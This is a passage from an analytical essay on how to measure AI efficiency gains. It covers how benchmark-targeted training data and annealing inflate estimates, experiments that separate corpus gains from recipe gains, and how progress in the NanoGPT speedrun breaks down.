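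Ivanov also tested Ord's objection by measuring perplexity separately on web text, code and miscellaneous text. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the 52 percent. This somewhat supports using code as a test, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's curve is distorted. Large models predict almost everything better than small ones, so a sample with such a wide range of model sizes would show strong correlations even if newer models had a moderate extra advantage on code. Also, none of the tests used a developer's own private code.

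### What companies would need to publish

Cotra and Denain discuss what additional data would help interpret OpenAI's curve. To divide the fall in loss among compute, data and methods, outsiders would need at least the following:

- **The training compute, parameters and tokens of each model.** These would show how much of the fall an unchanged recipe and corpus would have produced through scale alone.
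- **The makeup of each corpus.** This includes the share of code, the number of distinct tokens and how often the developer repeated them.
- **Loss in bits per byte on several private texts, including prose.** A large improvement on code with little improvement elsewhere would point to the corpus.
- **A scaling curve for an older setup, and the loss of the new setup at the older compute budget.** Davidson asks companies for figures of this kind.
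- **Runs that combine the old recipe with the new corpus, and the new recipe with the old corpus.** Without them, the comparison of setups gives only the combined gain from methods and data.

Companies could publish the last two items from training runs much smaller than those for their best models, without revealing how the new recipe works or what the corpus contains. If the gains changed with scale, the companies would need to repeat the runs at several compute budgets.

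## How benchmark-targeted data inflates efficiency estimates

Benchmark scores can reflect benefits of better training data that loss on a fixed text misses. Using perplexity, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of three each year. Estimates based on benchmarks usually show faster progress. Some of the difference is expected, because the benchmark estimates cover later years and include some training after pretraining. But developers also train on text that resembles the tests, which can raise scores much more than it raises ability on other tasks.

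### Three estimates from test scores

The most direct method is to pick a score and track how much compute models need to reach it. Aaron Scher did this in 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), using an average of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of a series of scores, Scher selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year for a score of 20 and about 30,000-fold a year for a score of 45. The median was 16-fold a year, and an average using Scher's own weights was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. Most of the lines were fitted to between two and eight models.

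*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and four coauthors, combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b controls how sharply scores rise. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can also compare models that have no test in common. Ho's team then related capability to training compute F by

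C_m = k ln F + q,

where q stands for software quality, including the quality of the data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since the models within each family shared the same algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. With k from Llama 2 alone the factor would be 4, and with k from Llama 3.1 alone it would be 20.

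The third estimate, from comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b on MMLU, is that the compute needed for a given score fell 2- to 5-fold a year. Epoch AI used the trend in MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute the newer model's score would normally take. Over five years, the yearly rate compounds to a factor of about 30 to 3,000.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
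|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Average of ten benchmarks | 16- or 57-fold | 2- to 200-fold (Scher's overall view) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scale built from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
| Epoch AI | MMLU | – | 2- to 5-fold |

In all three, developers of the older models had less opportunity to train them for the test. MMLU came out a few months after GPT-3, so OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 for it. By the time gpt-oss-20b came out, MMLU had been a standard test for years. Scher acknowledges a similar problem with the Artificial Analysis average, which relies heavily on tool-use tasks. Hardly anyone trained models for such tasks two years earlier.

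Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the 38-benchmark study, thinks Scher's figures are too high, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks. Scher accepts this as an important limitation. Shah still agrees that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

Scher's method is especially sensitive to this tuning because it selects the model that reached each score with the least compute. Scher notes that this favors models with underestimated compute. It will also favor models whose training data fits the ten tests unusually well.

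### How annealing works

Developers can target a test with little compute by changing the data at the end of pretraining. For most of a run, the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, is relatively high, and web text usually makes up much of the mixture. In the last stretch, called annealing or mid-training, developers increase the share of selected text, such as mathematics, code and questions with worked answers, and steadily lower the learning rate, often to zero. The smaller steps let the parameters settle instead of moving back and forth, and no later text overwrites what the model learns in this stage. Developers then test the model and can return to the checkpoint saved before this stage to try a different mixture.

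*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used short annealing runs to judge new datasets. Meta took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and lowered its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens. The new dataset made up 30 percent of the mixture, and the usual data made up the rest. Those 40 billion tokens are less than 0.3 percent of the roughly 15 trillion in the full training run.

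Meta also tested adding the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), to the annealing data. These training sets are practice problems that the benchmarks' creators publish alongside the test questions. Annealing on them improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0 percent on GSM8K and 6.4 percent on MATH. The 405-billion-parameter model barely improved, and Meta concluded that its largest model could already reason well enough without practice on these tasks.

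Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the annealing data for its released models, but it gave extra weight to high-quality code and mathematics, which it had found to raise scores on important benchmarks. It also chose its main pretraining mixture partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks. That mixture was about 25 percent mathematics and reasoning and 17 percent code.

*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) also reports using GSM8K to track progress while testing annealing mixtures, four in runs of 40 million tokens and six in runs of 5 billion. The final mixture put more weight on mathematics, but the model still scored below the best models on GSM8K, which the developers attribute to a lack of mathematical text in their corpus.

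The difference between Meta's two models matters for efficiency estimates. If training on a task helps small models much more than large ones, it will inflate estimates of catch-up progress, which depend on small models reaching scores that once required large ones. It would have less effect on estimates for the most capable models.

### Giving every model the same practice

Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's corpus to see how much of it resembles a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, work around this by giving every model the same training for the test before evaluating it. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding questions and answers to the corpus or choosing text by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider such training acceptable,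 or at least unavoidable.

They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that date, developers' reports began to mention such practices. To compare models at equal compute, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θn + r.

A is a model's accuracy, C is its training compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c is the compute at which models start to beat guessing, and α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C. The variable n is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

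The team then trained all 56 models further on the same material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks (30 million tokens). For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems (200 million tokens). Training made three passes through each set. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both tests. Older models had improved much more, sometimes from chance-level accuracy, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

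To check this explanation, they tried to reproduce the newer models' lead using only older models. They gave some copies of these models one pass over the practice material. Those copies led the others by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. When every copy then received the full practice, this lead disappeared too.

The practice also changed comparisons between developers. Before the practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 and the older Pythia models at every level of compute, and Pythia did no better than guessing. Afterward, all three families followed nearly the same curve. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

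Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much models released after November 2023 had raised the best score available at each level of compute. Giving all models the same training on the test task reduced this improvement to about a sixth of its original size. They suggest that training on the test task may be the main way model families have become more efficient by this measure.

Newer models may still have made real progress. Developers had overtrained many of them, yet Llama 3 8B, for example, closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute. Better data or methods probably offset the inefficiency of overtraining, so the real gain could be roughly 2- to 4-fold despite the similar scores.

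The practice material may also have taught the older models some mathematics, as well as the expected answer format. If so, the newer models' lead was a real difference in skill, but a small amount of extra training could remove it.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to training after pretraining. Practice sets for reasoning tests are hard to choose, and different choices changed one model's score on 500 MATH problems by more than 16 points. Wang and Heckel therefore had models practise on the test's own questions, without the answers. They first taught the format with a single solved example, then used reinforcement learning to reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Models did almost as well on questions held out of this practice as on the questions they had practised.

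Wang and Heckel tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and several versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. In published results, these versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After every model received the same practice training, almost none of this lead remained, although a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent advantage. However, the practice training resembles the reinforcement learning used to produce some of the other versions. The base model may have caught up because of this similar training, so the result doesn't prove that it already had the same ability.

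### Practice and leaked questions

Training on the test task, meaning training on questions similar to those in the benchmark, can improve a model's answers to questions it has never seen. It differs from leakage, in which the test questions themselves get into the training corpus and a model can memorize them without being able to answer new ones.

Newly written questions can reveal leakage. In 2024 Scale AI produced GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that scores much lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K has probably memorized some of the public problems or others very close to them. Some model families scored clearly lower on the new problems, while most leading models did about equally well on both sets. But equal scores don't rule out training on the test task, since a model trained on many school word problems should do well on both.

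Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated memorization from skill at multiple-choice questions by changing the question format. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by which answer a model considers the most likely continuation of the text, and newer models did not outperform older ones this way. When the team instead listed the possible answers and asked models to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models took a large lead. The reverse change to MMLU removed their lead there. If newer models had only memorized the questions and answers, they should have done better in both formats, so their advantage was mostly in answering multiple-choice questions.

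*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides similar evidence from pretraining, with a method that selects web pages for their similarity to benchmark questions. Removing pages that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average score only from 62.5 to 62.3. Selecting pages by similarity to practice questions worked as well as using the test questions. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from text similar to the benchmark questions rather than from leaked questions, so an efficiency estimate would still be inflated after the leaked questions were removed.

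### A tenfold gain from 2 percent of the tokens

A short annealing phase can look like a large gain in efficiency, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. With this setup, ten times as much compute adds 20 points on each of three tests. A year later, the developer repeats the run with the same model recipe but replaces the last 40 billion tokens with mathematics problems in the style of the first test.

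| Test | Old score | New score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, practised format | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| School mathematics, unfamiliar format | 30 | 34 | 1.6 |
| History | 50 | 49 | 0.9 |
| Average of the three | 36.7 | 44.3 | 2.4 |

The compute-equivalent gain in each row is 10 raised to the power of the score change divided by 20. An estimate based only on the first test would show tenfold progress in a year, even though the model became slightly worse at history. Averaging several tests reduces the effect, but the average still gives a gain of 2.4, which is higher than the gain on either test the developer did not target.

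The tenfold figure is a real data gain on the first test and is wrong only as an estimate of how much compute the new data would save on other tasks. Training the old model on the same 40 billion tokens of practice after its original run would take 2 percent more compute. If this extra training raised its score to 50, the tenfold lead on that test would disappear.

The practice data used by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had an effect of similar size. The older models they tested began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² FLOP. After training on 64,000 multiple-choice practice questions, models of the same generation began to do so at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 17 times less compute. The questions contained roughly 20 million tokens, less than 0.01 percent of the text that models at the original threshold had processed.

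### Whether targeted gains carry over

A developer could reply that targeted training is a real gain if it also makes models better at new tasks. A model trained on school mathematics may learn to work through problems in steps, which would also help with physics or accounting. Millidge's comparison with a child drilled for exams allows for this, since schooling also teaches things that exams don't test.

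The page-selection experiments chose text for one group of benchmarks and tested models on another. The method, BETR, represents benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web pages as lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. It ranks each sampled page by its similarity to the closest question, then trains a small classifier to pick out the top tenth of the whole corpus. When the targets were ten common benchmarks, reaching a given average score on them took 1.8 times as much compute with text chosen by DCLM-Baseline's filter as with text chosen by BETR, and 4.7 times as much with unfiltered text.

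The result looked different on 39 other benchmarks. The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| How the text was chosen | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Text chosen for the ten benchmarks gave the best results on them and the worst on the other 39. That corpus is therefore more efficient than DCLM-Baseline when measured on the ten, but less efficient when measured on the rest. Choosing text for a narrower target hurt results on other benchmarks more. In shorter runs, a model trained on text chosen for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, scored 27.0 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25. A model trained on text chosen for MMLU scored 53.0.

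Choosing text for many benchmarks improved scores on other benchmarks more reliably than choosing it for a few. Models trained on text chosen for the 39 benchmarks scored slightly higher on the ten common ones than models trained on DCLM-Baseline, although the text was not chosen for those ten. In further tests, targeting up to five of the 39 benchmarks did not consistently improve scores on the ten, but targeting more of them did. A developer who targets many varied benchmarks may therefore get text that is better in general, while one who targets a few mostly improves scores on those few.

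Some of DCLM-Baseline's advantage may come from targeting. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that its filter, which was trained partly on instructions and answers, may favor text that resembles test tasks. DCLM-Baseline's strong result on the 39 benchmarks is weak evidence that its benefits are broad, because those benchmarks came from the DataComp-LM project's own test collection.

Results for released models give more support to the view that gains carry over to other benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* divided recent benchmarks into those on which a major laboratory had published its own results and those on which none had. If laboratories trained mainly for the tests they publicize, their models should look more capable on the first group. The difference was 0.12 units on the paper's scale, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, and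 could be due to chance.

The test can miss a lot, however. At the average k of 0.168, a difference of 0.12 units corresponds to about a twofold difference in compute. If the whole difference had arisen in one year and fully affected the index, the true gain for that year would be about threefold instead of sixfold. The division of benchmarks is also crude. For instance, practice for a publicized programming test should also help with an unpublicized one with a similar format, and the comparison would not detect this.

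Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress sped up after reasoning models arrived in 2024. The three were the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. On these measures, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, models improved steadily but showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the results best. The benchmark consists of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve by writing code, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such restrictions. If so, much of the recent speed-up has not carried over even to another kind of programming.

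The evidence from WeirdML V2 is limited because Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect. The speed-up also came largely from training after pretraining, so it is weak evidence about pretraining text. Epoch AI also cautions more generally that the three accelerating measures lean toward programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. Laboratories have targeted both subjects, and progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check.

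In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Ho thinks tuning to benchmarks should make people only slightly more skeptical of estimates of fast progress, because models generalize to some extent. That seems reasonable for an index of many varied tests. More skepticism is appropriate for estimates based on one or two popular tests, especially when small models set the trend.

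## Experiments that vary the corpus and the model recipe separately

In September 2026, Patel and Han measured data gains and method gains separately by training old recipes on new text and new recipes on old text, much as Millidge had proposed. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, fixes the corpus and target loss, so contestants compete on methods alone.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one openly published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with improvements to the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, position encoding and normalization. The corpora run from OpenWebText, a small dataset of pages linked from Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb, which was filtered with a classifier. Pairing every recipe with every corpus gives 49 combinations.

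Patel and Han used five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, each about three times the one before. At each budget they varied the model size and kept the size with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. They then compared models by their average score on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, passages of 2,048 tokens and the same batch size.

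An old recipe can look bad because its learning rate is wrong, so the researchers searched for good rates at five combinations of model size and training length and fitted a formula to the results. The formula had the same exponents for all the recipes but a separate constant for each. OLMo 2 was the exception, since its developers had already published learning rates for small models.

The researchers calculated each gain by finding the smallest amount of compute at which the newer setup matched the score that a reference setup reached with 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gain was 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for recipes. With the newest corpus, a model therefore needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the reference score.

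Patel and Han summarize this as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. That ratio is misleading, because a recipe that gave no gain (a factor of 1) would still appear to have contributed a twelfth as much as data. Measured in doublings of compute, data contributed 3.6 and recipes 1.9, so data contributed about 1.9 times as much as recipes.

### The combined gain is smaller than the product

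Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. If that were true of compute, the newest recipe on the newest corpus would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times as efficient as the oldest pair. They also measured the combined gain directly, and it was much smaller:

| What changed | Gain per year | Error range | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 | 12 |
| Model recipe | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 | 3.7 |
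| Both together | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | 15 |

The lowest yearly rates for the corpus and the recipe multiply to a 26-fold gain over six years, while the highest combined rate gives only a 20-fold gain. Random variation between runs therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The gains therefore overlap, and the division of credit depends on which change comes first. The combined gain is worth 3.9 doublings:

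| Order of adoption | Doublings credited to data | Doublings credited to the recipe | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New corpus first | 3.6 | 0.3 | 92% |
| New recipe first | 2.0 | 1.9 | 52% |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | 2.8 | 1.1 | 72% |

Data accounts for at least half of the gain in either order, but "mostly data" fairly describes only the first row. Once the new corpus is in place, the new recipe adds only a 1.25-fold gain. The calculation assumes that Patel and Han measured both separate gains from the 2019 pair. The shares would be different if, for example, they measured the recipes on a later corpus.

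### Why additive scores do not settle the question

The claim that recipe and corpus have independent effects rests on a test of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Patel and Han fitted a formula in which a model's score is an overall average plus one number for its recipe and one for its corpus. The formula explained 88 percent of the variance in scores, leaving 12 percent for interactions and noise.

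Gains that add when measured in points multiply when measured in compute only if extra compute raises every setup's score at the same rate. As a hypothetical example of unequal rates, suppose that at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP the new recipe adds 2 points on either corpus and the new corpus adds 6 points with either recipe, but scores rise twice as fast with compute on the new corpus. The old setup reaches the target score of 40 points with 10¹⁹ FLOP.

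| Setup | Score at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Points per tenfold compute | Compute to reach 40 points | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old corpus | 38 | 4 | 10 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| New recipe, old corpus | 40 | 4 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 |
| Old recipe, new corpus | 44 | 8 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 10 |
| New recipe, new corpus | 46 | 8 | 0.56 × 10¹⁸ | 18 |

The scores are additive, but the combined compute-equivalent gain is 18-fold instead of 32-fold because each point takes less additional compute to gain on the new corpus. The recipe's 2 points are therefore equivalent to a 3.2-fold increase in compute on the old corpus but only a 1.8-fold increase on the new one.

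An additive formula can fit well even when the overlap is large. If the doublings for the four extreme setups are 0, 3.6, 1.9 and 3.9, an additive formula explains 94 percent of their variance, although the combined gain is only a third of the product of the separate gains. Most of the variance comes from the large difference between the old and new corpora. An additive fit that explains 88 percent of the variance is therefore compatible with the overlap in the direct measurement.

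Some of the overlap may come from comparing recipes at different scales. The separate recipe gain comes from comparing runs of 10¹⁹ and about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the newest corpus, both recipes reach the same target with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the newer recipe helps more in larger runs, it will add less in these smaller ones.

Estimates for the years between 2019 and 2025 are even less certain. The GPT-NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a reversal that Patel and Han suspect is noise in the benchmark scores. The Pile, a 2020 corpus, also gave a lower score than OpenWebText. Matching the reference score with either the GPT-NeoX recipe or the Pile would take more compute than the largest budget, so Patel and Han extrapolated. The 12.0 and 3.7 figures do not depend on these extrapolations, but a year-by-year history would.

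### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment hardly tests the value of more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText is large enough for that without repetition, so the twelvefold gain comes mainly from the kind of text in each corpus. At the same ratio, OpenWebText would run out at about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, just beyond the largest budget. Larger runs would therefore add a gain from data quantity that this experiment could not measure.

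Other effects of scale could reduce the data gain. Patel and Han point out that large models tolerate poor text better and that strict filtering makes long training runs repeat text. The largest training runs use about 50 million times as much compute as the largest run in the experiment, so even the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

The choice of tests matters at any scale. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical and scientific papers, computer code, patents and court opinions. Patel and Han attribute its poor result to how little such text helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They also expect the Pile, which is much bigger than OpenWebText, to overtake it in larger runs. A developer building a model for programmers or lawyers might well have considered the Pile an improvement in 2020. The twelvefold figure measures the gain on OLMES, and Patel and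 Han expect very different numbers on tests of coding or problem-solving.

Recent corpora may also have an advantage on OLMES because their makers chose text partly by its effect on similar benchmarks. Unlike Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Patel and Han did not give every model the same practice questions first, so some of the 12.0 may reflect familiarity with the type of question.

Random variation is less of a concern for the headline gains than for the grid, because each point on the curves behind the gains uses at least three runs with different random seeds, while each of the grid's 49 cells has only one run. Patel and Han tuned only the peak learning rate, and they consider the recipe gains more uncertain than their error bars show. Training with their version of GPT-3's recipe was unstable on the Pile.

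Both gains leave out important sources of progress. The data gain excludes synthetic text and material written by paid experts. The recipe gain excludes better tokenizers, because the models share one, and misses improvements designed for long passages, because the experiments use short ones. Patel and Han cite omissions like these to explain why their combined rate of 1.57-fold a year is far below the threefold central estimate of Ho and colleagues. Their rate is still just inside the published interval for that estimate, which starts at 1.5-fold.

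### Methods that make larger runs possible

Patel and Han argue that work on models still mattered, mainly because it made more compute usable rather than because it saved compute. As models, passages and computer clusters grow, training can fail in new ways: the corrections to the parameters can become enormous or vanish, memory can run out, and processors can sit idle waiting for data. Patel and Han credit much of model research with removing such obstacles, through stable normalization, mixtures of experts and FlashAttention, which computes attention with less memory traffic.

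A compute-equivalent gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot capture this contribution, because GPT-2's recipe still works at that size. Where an old recipe fails completely, the gain has no finite value. Millidge supports the general point in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), arguing that scaling succeeds only with careful engineering, which helps explain why the field took so long to discover scaling.

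The argument is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP using an architecture close to GPT-2's, so old designs scaled further than the argument might imply. The obstacles that newer methods removed may have become serious only above that amount of compute, or may have raised the cost of large runs without preventing them.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full grid. A reader of the essay objected that Patel and Han should have compared models by generative perplexity, which usually measures how predictable one model's writing is to a second model. This would avoid benchmark questions, but the result would depend on the second model and its training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) takes less compute because it uses existing open models to estimate how architecture and the makeup of the corpus affect benchmark scores. It covers more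 models than an experiment could train, but it cannot replace an experiment because developers chose each model's architecture and corpus for their own reasons.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, roughly the level of the smallest GPT-2. The main contest allows about 124 million active parameters per token. Everyone uses the same corpus and hardware, so better training text cannot explain a faster time. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Some of the main stages were:

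| Stage | Training time | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program, May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| Muon optimizer introduced | 24.9 minutes | 1.8 |
| Tenth entry in the record list | 7.8 minutes | 5.8 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31 |
| Best time before October 28, 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| Model given hints from a lookup table | 6.7 seconds | 403 |

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports the last two times. The 6.7-second run used text beyond what the model trained on, so the 68-fold speed-up better measures progress in methods.

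Even the 68-fold figure does not measure how fast researchers discovered new methods after 2024, because the starting program was behind the state of the art and early contestants mostly added techniques that others had already published. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 in the first 31-fold speed-up to ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work and 1.6 to ideas invented for the contest. One of those inventions, Muon, reduced the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes and was later used in much larger models, including Kimi K2.

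### Separating hardware-specific gains

Training can take less time with the same number of operations if a program makes fuller use of its processors. Three early records in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gained speed mainly in this way. Contestants spread Muon's extra work across the eight processors, upgraded the PyTorch software library and switched intermediate values to a 16-bit format. Together these records made training 1.33 times as fast. The PyTorch upgrade alone, which Byrnes uses as an example of such gains, contributed 9 percent.

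Brunborg's list gives the cause of each record since January 2025. The records attributed only to faster low-level programs or to changes in communication between processors, number formats or PyTorch versions together account for roughly another 1.3-fold speed-up by the time the record reached 67.6 seconds. METR adds a 30 percent speed-up from FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for computing attention efficiently. The engineering gains come to about 2.3-fold in all, out of a total speed-up of 40-fold at that point. Many other records combined engineering with changes to the model, so engineering's true share could be higher. The next record, at 39.9 seconds, is especially hard to divide because it combined a new set of optimizers, a larger lookup table, 8-bit arithmetic and other changes.

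Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), estimates a much smaller hardware-specific gain of about 1.1-fold over the whole contest up to early 2026. Gundlach used AI models to work out how many operations each record took. The two figures can both be right, because Gundlach measures the net effect. A smaller batch, for example, may save operations but leave processors less busy, so contestants need better engineering to recover the lost speed. On either estimate, most of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations.

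The starting program was already efficient, so the contest may also miss earlier hardware-specific gains. Gundlach compares the cost of training the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 with the cost of Karpathy's 2024 reproduction. After allowing for cheaper hardware and fewer operations, about a 2.25-fold saving remains, which could come from fuller use of the processors. The original run's details are uncertain, so the true figure could be close to 1 or considerably higher.

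### Why the speedrun shows larger method gains

Gundlach treats the roughly 30-fold speed-up as the progress in methods since GPT-2's release in 2019, because much of it came from catching up. That gives a 1.61-fold gain in operations per year, which would compound to about 17-fold over six years. Patel and Han measured only 3.7-fold for recipes, even though both studies used small models.

Much of the difference probably arises because contestants optimized for one model size, one corpus and one target, while Patel and Han used general recipes that developers had published for other purposes. Several records depend on details of the test. One matches a limit in the attention code to the distribution of document lengths in FineWeb, and another excludes impossible next tokens when measuring the loss. Such changes fit the method to the test, much as training on benchmark-like text fits the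 data to it. OLMo 2 also lacks some of the contest's best ideas, including Muon.

The speedrun and Patel and Han's comparison also have different starting points. The first speedrun record came largely from tuning the learning rate, which Patel and Han did for every recipe before comparing them. Their 3.7-fold gain is therefore a better estimate of what published recipes added at small scale, while the speedrun shows how much further methods can improve when many people work on one task.

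Some of the speedrun's progress carries over to other models. Gundlach finds similar gains for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains are slightly larger for the smaller model. The contest's founder has said that some techniques probably won't scale. Karpathy also added many of the contest's improvements to nanochat, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). But nanochat's saving over GPT-2 also reflects cheaper hardware and better text, so it is weak evidence of how well the contest's methods transferred.

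To include the effect of data in the speedrun's history, Gundlach uses Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu. The largest reproduction matched the original model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with fewer than 30 billion tokens. Karpathy believes the original processed about 100 billion, so the reduction would be 3- to 4-fold. The smallest reproduction needed fewer than 10 billion tokens, a reduction of about tenfold if its original run was equally long.

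These savings reflect better use of text as well as better text. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on many passes over its small corpus, while the reproductions mostly used fresh text and a better ratio of tokens to parameters. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone gave a 2- to 4-fold saving, and that the two together gave about a tenfold saving.

Multiplying the tenfold gain from data and its use by the 30-fold gain from methods gives a 300-fold total, or 8.2 doublings, of which data and its use account for 40 percent. Counting only data quality, at 2- to 4-fold, data's share would be 17 to 29 percent. Both estimates are well below the 52 to 92 percent in Patel and Han's experiment. They are also weaker evidence, because they combine data gains on HellaSwag with method gains in FineWeb loss, and nobody has measured how the contest's methods perform on GPT-2's original corpus. The methods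 might have gained more or less on that corpus, so multiplying the two factors could be as misleading as multiplying 12.0 by 3.7.

### When a faster method uses more data

The 6.7-second run shows how extra data can enter a contest about methods. Brunborg used the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens. The table records which tokens followed many short sequences. During training and testing, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. For example, after "If you prick us, do we not", the table can supply "bleed" even if the model never trained on *The Merchant of Venice*.

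On several passages that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, the model with hints had losses of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without them. Most of the overall improvement, however, came from more ordinary phrases. The hints made training about six times as fast as the previous record, but the usual estimate of 6ND operations doesn't count the work of building the table or the text in it. Using the table is a new method, but much of its value depends on having more text than the model could read in a few seconds of training.
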